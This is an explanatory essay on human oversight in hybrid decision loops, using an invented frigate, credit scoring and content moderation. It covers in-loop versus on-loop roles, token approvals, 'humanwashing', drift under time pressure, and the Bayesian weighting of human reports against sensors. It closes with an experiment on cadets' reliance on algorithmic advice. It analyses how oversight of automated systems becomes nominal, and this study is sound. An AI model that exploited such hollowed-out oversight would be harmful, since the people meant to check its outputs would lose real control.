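# Combining human judgement with machine sensors, and telling real human decisions from nominal ones

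## What a hybrid decision loop is, and how a human can be part of it in name only

In a hybrid decision loop, human judgement and machine output both feed into a decision that a person or machine then carries out, often repeatedly. Warships use these loops to defend against missiles, armed forces to choose targets, banks to grant credit and social networks to remove posts. The machine's part is often a decision-support system, software that finds, ranks or recommends options and leaves the formal choice to a person.

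Even when a person makes the formal choice, it can be unclear who made the decision. A log may record that an officer approved a launch, but not whether the officer weighed the evidence for two minutes or pressed a button because a symbol turned red. The common terms for these cases, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", have long been used in the debate about weapons, where even basic terms remain unsettled. The Pentagon is pushing to put AI into weapons systems, but Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

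### One decision, step by step

Imagine a frigate guarding merchant ships in a strait near a coastal airport. Its radar picks up an object 60 kilometres away and 4,000 metres up, descending as it approaches at 200 metres a second. It could be a missile or a business jet coming in to land. At that speed it will reach the ship in 300 seconds. Suppose the ship must launch any interceptor before the object comes within 20 kilometres, which will happen in 200 seconds. If the software takes 80 seconds to make a recommendation, the officer has two minutes left to decide.

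The ship is invented, but the steps follow the US Navy practice that Bath (2020) describes in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*. First, radars measure the object's position and speed, and the ship sends a coded radio signal to check whether it is friendly. People can contribute at this stage by pointing a sensor at a neglected sector or reporting what a lookout sees. Next, the software combines measurements from the ship's radars with those from other ships and aircraft into a "track", which is everything the system holds about one object. An operator can separate two objects that the software has merged, or add context. Bath noted that combat systems in 2020 did little to combine background knowledge and intelligence reports quantitatively with their own sensor data, so an officer who remembers that the airport reopened this morning may have evidence that the track lacks.

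The software then classifies the object by comparing its track with "doctrine", a set of rules that people wrote beforehand. Among other things, these rules set how much evidence is needed to label an object hostile. The officer can call the aircraft by radio, check the civil flight schedule or change the label. If several objects are approaching, the software ranks them by danger, and the officer can reorder them. The software then recommends a weapon and a launch time, based on which weapons the ship has left and which are likely to work. The officer can ask for a different weapon, or for jamming instead of a missile.

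At the next step, approval, the officer authorises the launch, refuses it or lets the time run out. Finally, the ship fires, the radar keeps measuring, and the schedule of engagements changes as new data arrive. A person could have contributed at each of these steps, but the approval may be the only one logged with a person's name.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose classifying human roles by their causal part in a decision. A human in the loop must contribute before the system's decision can take effect. A human on the loop can stop or change a decision that would otherwise take effect without them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch on a process that runs anyway. The easiest way to tell the roles apart is to ask what happens if the officer faints. The officer was in the loop if the missile stays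 in its launcher, and on the loop if it launches anyway after fifteen seconds.

One person can be both, because the role depends on the process. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes itself unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The frigate's officer might likewise have to approve long-range missile launches, be able to stop the close-in gun, and have no part in the gun's fastest engagements. Even then, the officer may have chosen the zone and speeds that trigger the gun. Baum and Laux count this as "anticipatory" control, provided that the settings concern this particular deployment and that someone can inspect the results and revise the settings, since choosing settings that nobody can revisit is ordinary design.

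This line falls between two adjacent levels of an older and much better-known classification. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-level scale of automation while studying remote-controlled underwater vehicles. It runs from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the human. In the 2000 version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it proceeds. This is one of nine steps on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind. The frigate example shows why. At level 5, an officer distracted by another contact lets a missile through, while at level 6 the same distraction can lead to the system shooting down a jet.

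Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also criticises the scale for putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line, which implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He puts them on separate axes instead. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

Writers on weapons also disagree about where approval belongs. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and classify required approval as *on* the loop, because the operator only reacts to a target that a program has selected. The table compares the schemes, though the match with the ten levels is approximate.

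| The officer's part | If the officer does nothing | Ten-level scale | Five-level scale | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberates about a specific target before any attack | No launch | 1 | In the loop | In the loop |
| Chooses from a program's list of targets | No launch | 2–3 | In the loop | In the loop |
| Approves the program's target | No launch | 5 | On the loop | In the loop |
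| Has a limited time to veto | Launch | 6 | On the loop | On the loop |
| Has no part in the engagement | Launch | 7–10 | Out of the loop | At most anticipatory control |

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to set a stricter test. It models the human as an "oracle", a source of answers that a program consults as it runs. A query to the human is real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and stopping the program does not count as an output. By this test, an officer who can only approve or refuse is doing "trivial monitoring". One who makes the final choice among several weapons performs an "endpoint action", and one who exchanges questions and answers with the software, with no fixed limit, has an "involved interaction".

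For air defence, this definition gives too little weight to refusal. The passengers of the business jet need the launch not to happen, and Chiodo and colleagues do allow that a person who can only halt a process may have a crucial safety role. The causal definition is too broad. It counts every mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, so it treats an officer who would approve anything the same as one who would have recognised the jet. It is still the better definition to work with, since anyone can check it by asking what happens when nobody acts. But it establishes only that approval was necessary, not whether different evidence would have led to a different decision. Baum and Laux say explicitly that a person who rubber-stamps every output is in the loop without overseeing anything.

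### Beside the machine or through it

A person's causal position also does not determine how they reach a judgement. They may judge beside the machine, forming a view they could have reached by other means and then comparing it with the machine's output. Or they may judge through the machine, forming a view that could not have had the same content without the machine's way of representing the situation. Baum and Laux call the first complementary intelligence and the second hybrid intelligence. Their use of "hybrid" is narrower than in "hybrid decision loop", which covers both.

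A person can judge beside the machine or perceive through it, whether they must approve each decision (in the loop) or can only step in to stop one (on the loop). A judge who weighs a risk score against the case file before passing sentence is in the loop and judges beside the machine. A surgeon operating with an augmented-reality overlay is also in the loop, but perceives tissue boundaries through the machine that they could not otherwise see. A supervisor who watches warehouse robots on camera and stops them when something looks wrong is on the loop and judges independently. A doctor who supervises an intensive care alarm system is harder to classify, because long use of the system has reshaped the doctor's sense of which patients are in danger. Even an override then draws partly on the model the doctor is supposed to be checking.

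The difference is one of degree, and judging through a machine is sometimes the only option. Nobody on the frigate can see an object 60 kilometres away, so the officer has to perceive it through the track display. The officer can still ask the airport whether a jet is due. If the officer does so before reading the software's label, the result is an independent judgement, meaning one formed from evidence other than the machine's conclusion and before seeing that conclusion. Once the officer has read the word "hostile" on the screen, an unanswered radio call can easily seem to confirm it. This is one way automation bias can arise, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

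### Three ways a machine's decision comes to look human

A **token approval** is a recorded human approval that adds no judgement, so the machine's output settles the outcome. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are pro forma, a banking software agent has more autonomy than its configuration or the bank's policy states. An officer who accepts every recommendation after three seconds, without looking at anything else, has in effect made a level-5 system automatic. Frequent agreement proves little by itself, because a careful officer working with accurate software will also agree nearly every time. A system's design can also make the human's role nominal. Chiodo and colleagues describe systems that ask people questions a computer could answer equally well, such as "What is 1+1?", and systems that ask for real judgement and then ignore it.

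Clyde (2021) points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that, on social networks, software decides which posts are suspect, and which of those to remove without review, before a human moderator sees anything. The moderator then ticks boxes that correspond to the company's policies. Similarly, suppose the frigate's radars form 200 tracks during a watch and the display shows as threats only the six that score above some threshold. The officer decides only about those six, because the threshold has already excluded the other 194. A ranking has the same effect when the officer has time to examine only the top of the list.

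Some of these choices lie deeper still. Tracking software smooths noisy measurements, in the simplest case by a rule of the form

new estimate = prediction + g × (measurement − prediction),

where the gain g lies between 0 and 1. Bath explains the trade-off: a small gain suppresses noise and helps the software predict far ahead, which an engagement decision requires, but it responds slowly when the object manoeuvres. Take a rule that predicts an unchanged rate of descent, with g = 0.2. A jet that had been descending at 20 metres a second and then levels off will still appear, five measurements later, to be descending at about 6.6 (20 × 0.8⁵). The officer who sees a diving object is looking partly at an engineer's choice of gain.

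The result can still be partly a human decision. An officer who set the threshold this morning for these waters, knowing what it would hide, made a decision in advance. But if a contractor set it years ago for the open ocean and nobody aboard knows its value, the officer is signing off on a choice that no one on the ship made.

**Machine findings under a person's name.** Suppose an analyst ashore sends the frigate a signed message assessing the object as hostile, but copied that assessment from a classifier running on the frigate's own radar data. The officer now counts two sources, one human and one machine, when there is only one. A similar problem arose in a civil case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores to lenders, whose staff formally decided on the loans. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that producing such a score could itself be an automated decision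 if the lender drew heavily on it. Chiodo and colleagues read the case as one in which a person appeared to complete the lender's decision but looked at nothing except the score.

### Disguise and drift

Some organisations have reasons to want a human in the loop in name only. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to a proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, that left out systems in which a human played a role. This gave firms an incentive to say that their products had a human in the loop without giving further detail. Clyde similarly complains that European data protection law lets a company escape some of its duties by setting up a review department, without reconsidering the technology. Bode and Watts cite evidence to a House of Lords committee that defence companies often play up the autonomy of their products in marketing but play it down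 before bodies such as the United Nations.

Control can also become nominal through drift, without any such motive. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in-the-loop control "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". The frigate's officer had two minutes for one object; if eight arrive together, the officer has fifteen seconds for each. Bode and Watts find that when air-defence systems operate at machine speed, a required approval turns into a time-limited veto in practice. The gate is still there, since nothing launches without approval, but the officer no longer has time to find a reason to refuse.

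The same drift can continue for decades. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles shortened the time to react, so navies adopted automatic guns such as the American Phalanx. Bode and Watts argue that the resulting habits shaped what governments regard as an appropriate human role, without public debate. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* had already applied the term "fully autonomous" to weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) kept that usage, although the Pentagon's directive has a separate category for "human-supervised" autonomous weapons.

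A log of approvals looks the same in either case, but the remedies differ. More staff or a slower pace can reverse drift, but neither will help if the organisation never meant the approval to matter. Drift can also become disguise, as when a commander learns that approvals now take fifteen seconds, changes nothing and keeps reporting that a human authorised every launch.

### Whether there is a loop at all

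Wilson and colleagues object to language that puts a system in the best possible light by mentioning a human without disclosing what that human does. They call this "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", and blame much of it on the loop metaphor. The remote-controlled machines that Sheridan studied had a real loop, in which sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to motors, and an operator could be part of the circuit. But when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", that person receives information and is not expected to act on it. Talk of a human in the loop therefore suggests that the person has control, when they may only be receiving information.

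They argue that deployed decision systems have no return path, because data arrive from many places and a decision goes out, but the outcome does not routinely go back to where the data came from. They accept that a loop exists when people correct a model while it learns, but this is meant to improve the model, not to provide oversight. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) criticises the phrase from within American military law and attributes part of its appeal to the reassurance people get from finding a place for themselves in or on the loop.

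The argument fits lending well, because an applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the bank gets no evidence that the refusal was a mistake. It fits air defence only in part. The frigate's radar measures the effect of each shot and the software revises its schedule, which is sensor-and-motor control of the kind Wilson and colleagues accept as a loop. But that loop corrects aim, and when a track vanishes the radar does not show whether the object was a missile or a jet. The officer was there to answer that question, and the frigate's loop may provide no more feedback on it than the bank gets on its refusals.

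Even an approval given without real judgement can be defended because it places a legal duty on someone. Chiodo and colleagues concede that when a person has signed off on an output, it may be easier to link the harm to that person's actions than if responsibility were spread across many parties. American legislators have taken up the same idea. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill so that humans retain authority over lethal force. Investigators can question a named officer and a court can try one, and an officer who knows this may check the output more carefully.

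But giving someone a duty does not give them the time or information to carry it out. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in the United States. The operator at the wheel, who was allegedly watching a phone, received the software's first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the operator bore all the criminal liability.

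## How to weight a human report against a machine sensor

The Uber operator had 0.2 seconds, too little time to judge anything. Suppose the frigate's officer has the full two minutes. The software has flagged a contact as hostile, and an observer elsewhere on the ship, working only from radio calls and the civil flight schedule, reports that it looks hostile too. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. If we know how often each source errs and whether the two tend to err together, we can use it to calculate exactly how much the second report raises the probability of an attack.

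### The basic rule

Take a strait in which one contact in 200 is hostile. Before any report, the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 199. Treat the radar and its classifying software as one sensor, which flags 95% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The weight of a flag is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the flag is if the contact is hostile than if it is not. Here that is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. The rule is

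posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each independent report.

One flag turns odds of 1/199 into 47.5/199, or about 0.24. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 19%.

When attackers are rare, most of a sensor's flags can be wrong even if it catches 95% of attackers and errs on only 2% of everything else. Of 20,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the sensor flags 95 of them. It also flags 398 of the 19,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 493 flags are right.

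The observer is much less accurate than the sensor but can still change the probability substantially. The observer reports "hostile" for 80% of hostile contacts and 10% of harmless ones, a ratio of 8. If the observer agrees with the flag, the odds rise eightfold to about 1.9, a probability of 66%. If the observer disagrees, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, and the probability falls to about 5%.

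The effect is strongest when the event is rare. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a machine that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A single flag puts the chance of disease at 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

The prior odds matter as much as the reports. If intelligence warns of an attack and one contact in ten is now hostile, the same flag means an 84% chance that the contact is hostile, and the observer's agreement raises it to 98%. But the officer must count the warning only once. If the observer has also heard it and leans towards "hostile" because of it, the observer's report partly repeats the warning.

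### When the second report is an echo

If the observer instead sees the flag first and repeats it, they will say "hostile" whenever the sensor does, whether the contact is a missile or a jet. The likelihood ratio of the second report is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 19%. The log still contains two confirmations, one from a machine and one from a person, just as it would if the probability were 66%.

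The general rule is that the second ratio has to come from contacts that the sensor has already flagged:

ratio of the second report = P(observer says "hostile" | hostile and flagged) / P(observer says "hostile" | harmless and flagged).

When the two sources err independently, this ratio equals the observer's ordinary ratio of 8. Otherwise it is usually smaller, and even a little copying can reduce it sharply. If the observer copies the flag one time in ten and judges independently the rest of the time, the ratio for agreement is 0.82 / 0.19, or 4.3, and the probability falls from 66% to 51%. If the observer copies half the time, the probability is 28%.

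An observer who sometimes copies the sensor will disagree with it less often, but every disagreement comes from an occasion when they did not copy, so it keeps its full weight and still lowers the probability to 5%. An officer who suspects that a colleague tends to go along with the screen should give less weight to the colleague's agreement but take their objections as seriously as before.

Two sources can also err together without either copying the other. A business jet that descends steeply with its radio off may fool the software and the observer for the same reason. Say the observer wrongly reports 10% of harmless contacts overall, but 40% of those the sensor wrongly flags. The ratio is then 2, and agreement gives 32%. A test of the observer alone would not reveal this, because the sensor wrongly flags so few harmless contacts that they hardly affect the observer's overall error rate.

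Amin and colleagues measure such overlap as the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. If an officer has six clues and the machine has four, three of them the same, the overlap is three quarters. An officer who treats the machine's clues as independent will count ten clues when there are only seven. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In Amin and colleagues' model, it can leave a person worse off for having seen a machine's recommendation, even an informative one. At moderate overlap, only a weak machine does this harm. At high overlap, the best arrangement is for either the person or the machine to decide alone, however good the machine is. They also show that overlap stays roughly constant as a machine improves, so long as it draws on the same pool of data. For example, a more accurate classifier running on the same radar still overlaps about as much with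 an officer who reads that radar.

People and machines tend to make different mistakes. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image-recognition networks classify 4,800 distorted photographs. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's and a network's underlying scores, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. On this evidence, a second opinion is more useful when it comes from a different kind of judge, though a correlation of 0.4 is far from independence.

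Often nobody knows how good the machine is at the task at hand. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when a person can still be certain of gaining from it. If the person's errors and the machine's are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person need only believe that the machine's output has some minimum connection with the truth, and giving that output a small weight will then help. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the machine must be better, or the person worse, in proportion to the correlation for a gain to be certain. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of human forecasters and language models were positively correlated. Instructing the models to look for factors that others had missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

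One practical remedy is to ignore near-duplicates. The search robot in *Knowing Where to Look* (2026) adds up evidence about objects as it moves, but ignores a new view unless it has moved at least 15 centimetres, turned 15 degrees or tilted its head 10 degrees since earlier views. A ship could similarly count a second report only if it rests on evidence the first did not use.

### How sure is sure enough

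None of this arithmetic says whether to fire. That depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose shooting down a harmless aircraft counts as ten times worse than failing to engage a hostile one. If the probability that the contact is hostile is p, firing has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p), and holding fire has an expected cost of p. Firing is better only when p exceeds 10/11, about 91%. In general,

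threshold = cost of a wrongful engagement / (cost of a wrongful engagement + cost of a miss).

When the sensor and the observer agree, the officer's probability is 66%, and the officer should hold fire. Another independent source with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise it to 94% and justify a launch. A report that only repeats the existing evidence would leave it at 66%.

The threshold also determines whether the observer's answer can change the decision to fire. Once the sensor has flagged a contact, the observer's answer moves the probability to either 66% or 5%. With a threshold of 91% the ship holds fire in both cases, and with a threshold of 2% it fires in both. The answer affects the decision only if the threshold lies between 5% and 66%, as it does when the two mistakes count equally and the threshold is 50%. A designer can therefore work out before the ship sails whether a human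 report will ever change the outcome.

Someone has to choose in advance a figure for how bad shooting down an airliner is compared with losing a frigate's crew, since nobody can sensibly weigh the two in two minutes. The figure is a value judgement, so sensor data can't supply it. If nobody chooses it openly, the software will still contain one. A program that fires or recommends firing whenever "hostile" is the more likely label treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

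Observers should also report only what the evidence suggests, and leave the officer who sets the threshold to weigh the consequences of a mistake. An observer who fears missing a missile may say "hostile" on slight evidence, which raises the observer's false-alarm rate and lowers the ratio. If the officer then applies a low threshold for the same reason, the fear of a miss is counted twice.

### Both must agree, or either is enough

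Few organisations multiply odds during an engagement, and most use a simpler rule, such as requiring two parties to agree. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from the economics of organisations. A "hierarchy" acts only if both parties say yes, and a "polyarchy" acts if either does. The paper proposes a third arrangement, in which a person and a machine judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. The table applies each rule to the 20,000 contacts, assuming independent errors and a second observer as good as the first.

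| Rule for engaging | Hostile contacts engaged (of 100) | Harmless contacts engaged (of 19,900) | Chance that an engaged contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor alone | 95 | 398 | 19% |
| Observer alone | 80 | 1,990 | 4% |
| Both must agree | 76 | 40 | 66% |
| Either is enough | 99 | 2,348 | 4% |
| Second observer breaks ties | 94 | 271 | 26% |

Requiring agreement cuts the number of harmless aircraft shot down by nine tenths but misses 19 more attackers. It is the best use of the two reports for any threshold between 5% and 66%. At a threshold of 91%, even this rule leads to too many engagements, and the ship would do better not to engage on these two sources at all. "Either is enough" would be right for launching missiles only if a miss were nearly 500 times as bad as a wrongful engagement. It makes much more sense for minor, reversible steps, such as pointing a second radar at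 the contact or calling it on the radio.

These results depend on the observer judging independently of the sensor. If the observer copies the sensor, requiring both to agree is no better than using the sensor alone, and 398 harmless aircraft are engaged instead of 40. The procedure still looks as strict as before, and each of the 398 has a human confirmation on file.

Under the tie-breaking rule, the ship needs the second observer for only about 12% of contacts. Across six sets of real judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos, Berger and colleagues found that the rule needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote of three people and was more accurate. Unlike the simpler rules, it also lets a designer adjust how readily the machine classifies a contact as hostile. If the machine always does so, one human judgement of "hostile" is enough, and if it never does,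 both humans have to judge the contact hostile.

### Averages and confidence

Another common rule is to average. This works for quantities. If a radar's estimate of distance is typically off by 100 metres and a lookout's by 500, and their errors are independent, the best combination weights each by the inverse of its squared error, about 96% for the radar and 4% for the lookout. Correlation changes the weights. With typical errors σ and correlation ρ,

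lookout's weight = (σ²radar − ρ σradar σlookout) / (σ²radar + σ²lookout − 2ρ σradar σlookout).

At a correlation of only 0.2, the lookout's weight here is exactly zero.

Averaging two probabilities can give a figure that is far too low. Alone, the sensor's flag implies 19% and the observer's report implies 4%. Their average is about 12%, but together the two reports justify 66%, because each adds evidence the other lacks. An average can never exceed the higher of the two figures. If the observer is only echoing the sensor, both figures are 19%, and the average is correctly 19% too. Averaging suits sources that share all their evidence, while multiplying ratios suits sources that share none. Most pairs of people and machines share some of their evidence.

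Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied parties that are all calibrated, so that the events to which each gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. They proved that any fixed way of turning the parties' probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This includes averaging, majority voting and following whoever is most confident. The exception is when another party is completely certain, which suggests a limited role for a second judge who intervenes only on obvious errors. To do better, a designer needs either independent sources or data on how the sources behave together.

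Within those limits, it helps if observers say how confident they are. Suppose an observer can report "hostile, sure" or "hostile, unsure". If the observer gives the sure report for 50% of hostile contacts and 2% of harmless ones, its ratio is 25. If the observer gives the unsure report for 30% and 8%, its ratio is 3.75. After a flag, the sure report raises the probability that the contact is hostile to 86%, and the unsure report raises it to 47%. An officer who hears only "hostile" has to use 66% in both cases.

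In the photograph experiment, Steyvers and colleagues tested how much confidence ratings improved the combined answer. On the most distorted images, combining a person's label with a network's gave the right answer 63.6% of the time. Adding only the person's confidence (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6%, adding only the network's raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%.

But a confidence score is useful only if it rises and falls with accuracy. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reused photographs from that experiment with a simpler method. Leaving confidence out did no harm, because the networks gave high confidence scores to nearly everything. In a second task, neuroscientists and language models had to tell real study results from altered ones. Both were more confident when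 they were right, and leaving confidence out made the combined judgments worse.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used confidence to choose between a person's answer and that of GPT-5-mini, a small language model. The best version of this method was right on 69.3% of questions, against 68.9% for the model alone. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those cases. On the tasks that involved detecting deception, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Air defence may have the same problem, since an attacker who successfully imitates a jet will be misidentified with high confidence.

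### Turning words into evidence

The observer has so far answered in one word, but real people say things like "he's coming in fast and he isn't talking". Engineers who work on data fusion, the combining of information from several sources, call sensor measurements "hard" data and human reports "soft" data. *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) points out that hard data already come in mathematical form, while the meaning of soft data depends on language and context. It adds that methods for expressing the uncertainty of soft data are fairly new.

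In principle the same rule applies to a human report: the system needs the probability that someone would say those words if the contact were hostile, and the probability if it were not. *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (2025) describes a neural network that estimates such likelihoods for locations. A person describes where a target is, the network converts the description into a likelihood for each part of the map, and a robot multiplies this by the likelihood from its own sensors. The robot and the person together found the target more often than either did alone, whatever the limit on search steps. The sensors helped most where the description was vague.

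A fusion system also has to allow for a source that has stopped working. One method, which *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* describes, adds a variable for whether the data are spurious. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the frigate's sensor is faulty and flags half of everything at random. The ratio of a flag becomes

(0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 13.3,

and the probability after one flag drops from 19% to 6%. The same doubt about the observer lowers their ratio only from 8 to 5.5. Doubt costs the better source more, because most of its weight came from how rarely it gave false alarms.

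Navies have long known that sources can be unreliable and can repeat one another. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes Horizon, a program meant for naval personnel such as sonar supervisors, which automatically discounts less reliable sources and has a separate rule for combining evidence that is not independent. The separate rule is needed because even a usually reliable source may be repeating another source's report, and discounting unreliable sources does not correct for that.

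Loops, in which data sources feed one another, are harder to deal with. *Sheaves are the canonical datastructure for sensor integration* (2016) warns that repeated Bayesian updating in a loop can settle on the wrong answer or never settle. On the frigate, an operator might label a track "probably hostile" after reading the software's score. If the software treats the label as new evidence and raises the score, and the operator treats the higher score as confirmation, the probability will climb without any new measurement. Storing the source of each piece of evidence prevents this, because the software can then leave out whatever began with its own output.

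### Handing the case over

A system can choose between the person's judgement and the machine's instead of combining them. In "learning to defer", software learns both to classify cases and to recognise which ones to pass to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is to pass on a case if the person is at least as likely to be right about it as the machine is with its best guess. The machine might itself classify a contact that follows a published air route, and hand over one whose behaviour has to be checked by phoning the airport.

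The rule as stated maximises accuracy, which is the wrong aim for the frigate. If one contact in 200 is hostile, a system that labels every contact harmless is right 99.5% of the time. A usable rule has to compare the expected harm of each choice, using the same ten-to-one ratio that set the threshold for firing.

Most such systems also assume that the person is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. If the false alarm rate of the frigate's observer rises from 10% to 20% over a watch, the ratio halves to 4, and a flag the observer agrees with has a 49% chance of being correct instead of 66%. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the person's recent record and sends them fewer cases as it worsens. In tests with simulated experts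 whose accuracy followed that of real image labellers, its accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than that of a system that ignored time.

This creates a difficulty, because the system learns how good the person is only from the cases it hands over. If it stops handing cases to a tired observer, it cannot detect that the observer has since slept. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case just to check. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses a related problem in which answers also arrive late and experts can take only so many cases, so whether to ask depends partly on how busy they are. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the method to several people who know different things and are not always available.

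Deferral can give a person full control of some decisions and none of the rest. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, between 93% and 99% of the final answers came from the machine. The person's judgement is decisive in the cases the software defers, but the software selects those cases, so the person never sees a contact that the software gets wrong with high confidence.

### Where the weights come from, and when they stop working

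To estimate a likelihood ratio, someone has to collect cases in which the truth is known and count how often each source was right. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If a trial with 200 harmless contacts produced four false flags, the 2% in the example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The ratio could then be anywhere from 190 down to 19, and the probability after one flag anywhere from 49% down to 9%.

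Estimating how the two sources err together takes far more data. Four false flags are too few to show much about what the observer does when the sensor is wrong. Collecting 100 would take about 5,000 harmless contacts, and the navy would have to record the observer's report on each contact before the observer saw the flag. Hostile contacts are even rarer, so a navy has to rely on exercises and simulations, where crews expect an attack and may behave differently. After a real engagement, the navy may never learn what the contact was, because the radar shows only that the track has vanished.

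With enough data, the usual tool is logistic regression, which Yáñez and colleagues used. It works with the logarithm of the odds, so that ratios add instead of multiplying:

log odds = starting value + weight₁ × sensor's report + weight₂ × observer's report.

Each report enters as a positive or negative number, further from zero if the source was more confident. The method fits both weights at once, so it partly accounts for overlap between the observer and the sensor. An observer who mostly repeats the sensor gets a small weight because their reports add little predictive information. But the weight is an average over past cases, so it will be wrong for an observer who judges independently on quiet days and copies the sensor on busy ones.

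Each weight also depends on the conditions in which it was measured. If the airport reopens, more jets will be descending, which changes both the share of contacts that are hostile and the sensor's false-alarm rate. A software update can alter the sensor's ratio overnight without anyone telling the observer. The only way to find the new weights is to record each source's reports separately and recount after every such change, although this is tedious.

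An adversary can deliberately lower the detection rate, for example by making a missile fly like an airliner, and a missing flag is then less reassuring. At a detection rate of 95%, a missing flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.98 and cuts the odds of an attack about twentyfold. If the disguise works on 70% of missiles, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.98, and a missing flag cuts the odds by only about 30%.

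The adversary may also want the ship to shoot down a harmless aircraft or waste its missiles. Suppose that false signals make one harmless contact in 20 look hostile for as long as the radar watches it. However many flags that radar raises, their combined ratio cannot exceed 20, because a harmless contact has at least a 1-in-20 chance of producing them all. If one contact in 200 is hostile, the flags can never raise the probability that a contact is hostile above about 9%. A report of "hostile" from an observer who has checked with the airport, and whom the false signals do not reach, would raise it to 45%.

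## How people use machine advice in experiments

An officer who knows how much weight a machine's report deserves may still give it too much or too little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested which of these mistakes future army officers tend to make. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. They used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it.

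Each cadet completed five practice rounds with feedback, then judged ten aircraft. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or an analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. Cadets received no advice one time in nine. The experimenters compared the cadets with 702 people from an earlier survey that used the same task, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

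The cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations and the public after 23%. The paper also reports these figures as 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference, but the ratio is similar. The comparison is more useful for the easier rounds, where anyone who looked carefully could check the answer. When the algorithm's advice was wrong in those rounds, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, with margins of error of three to four percentage points. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and familiarity with it.

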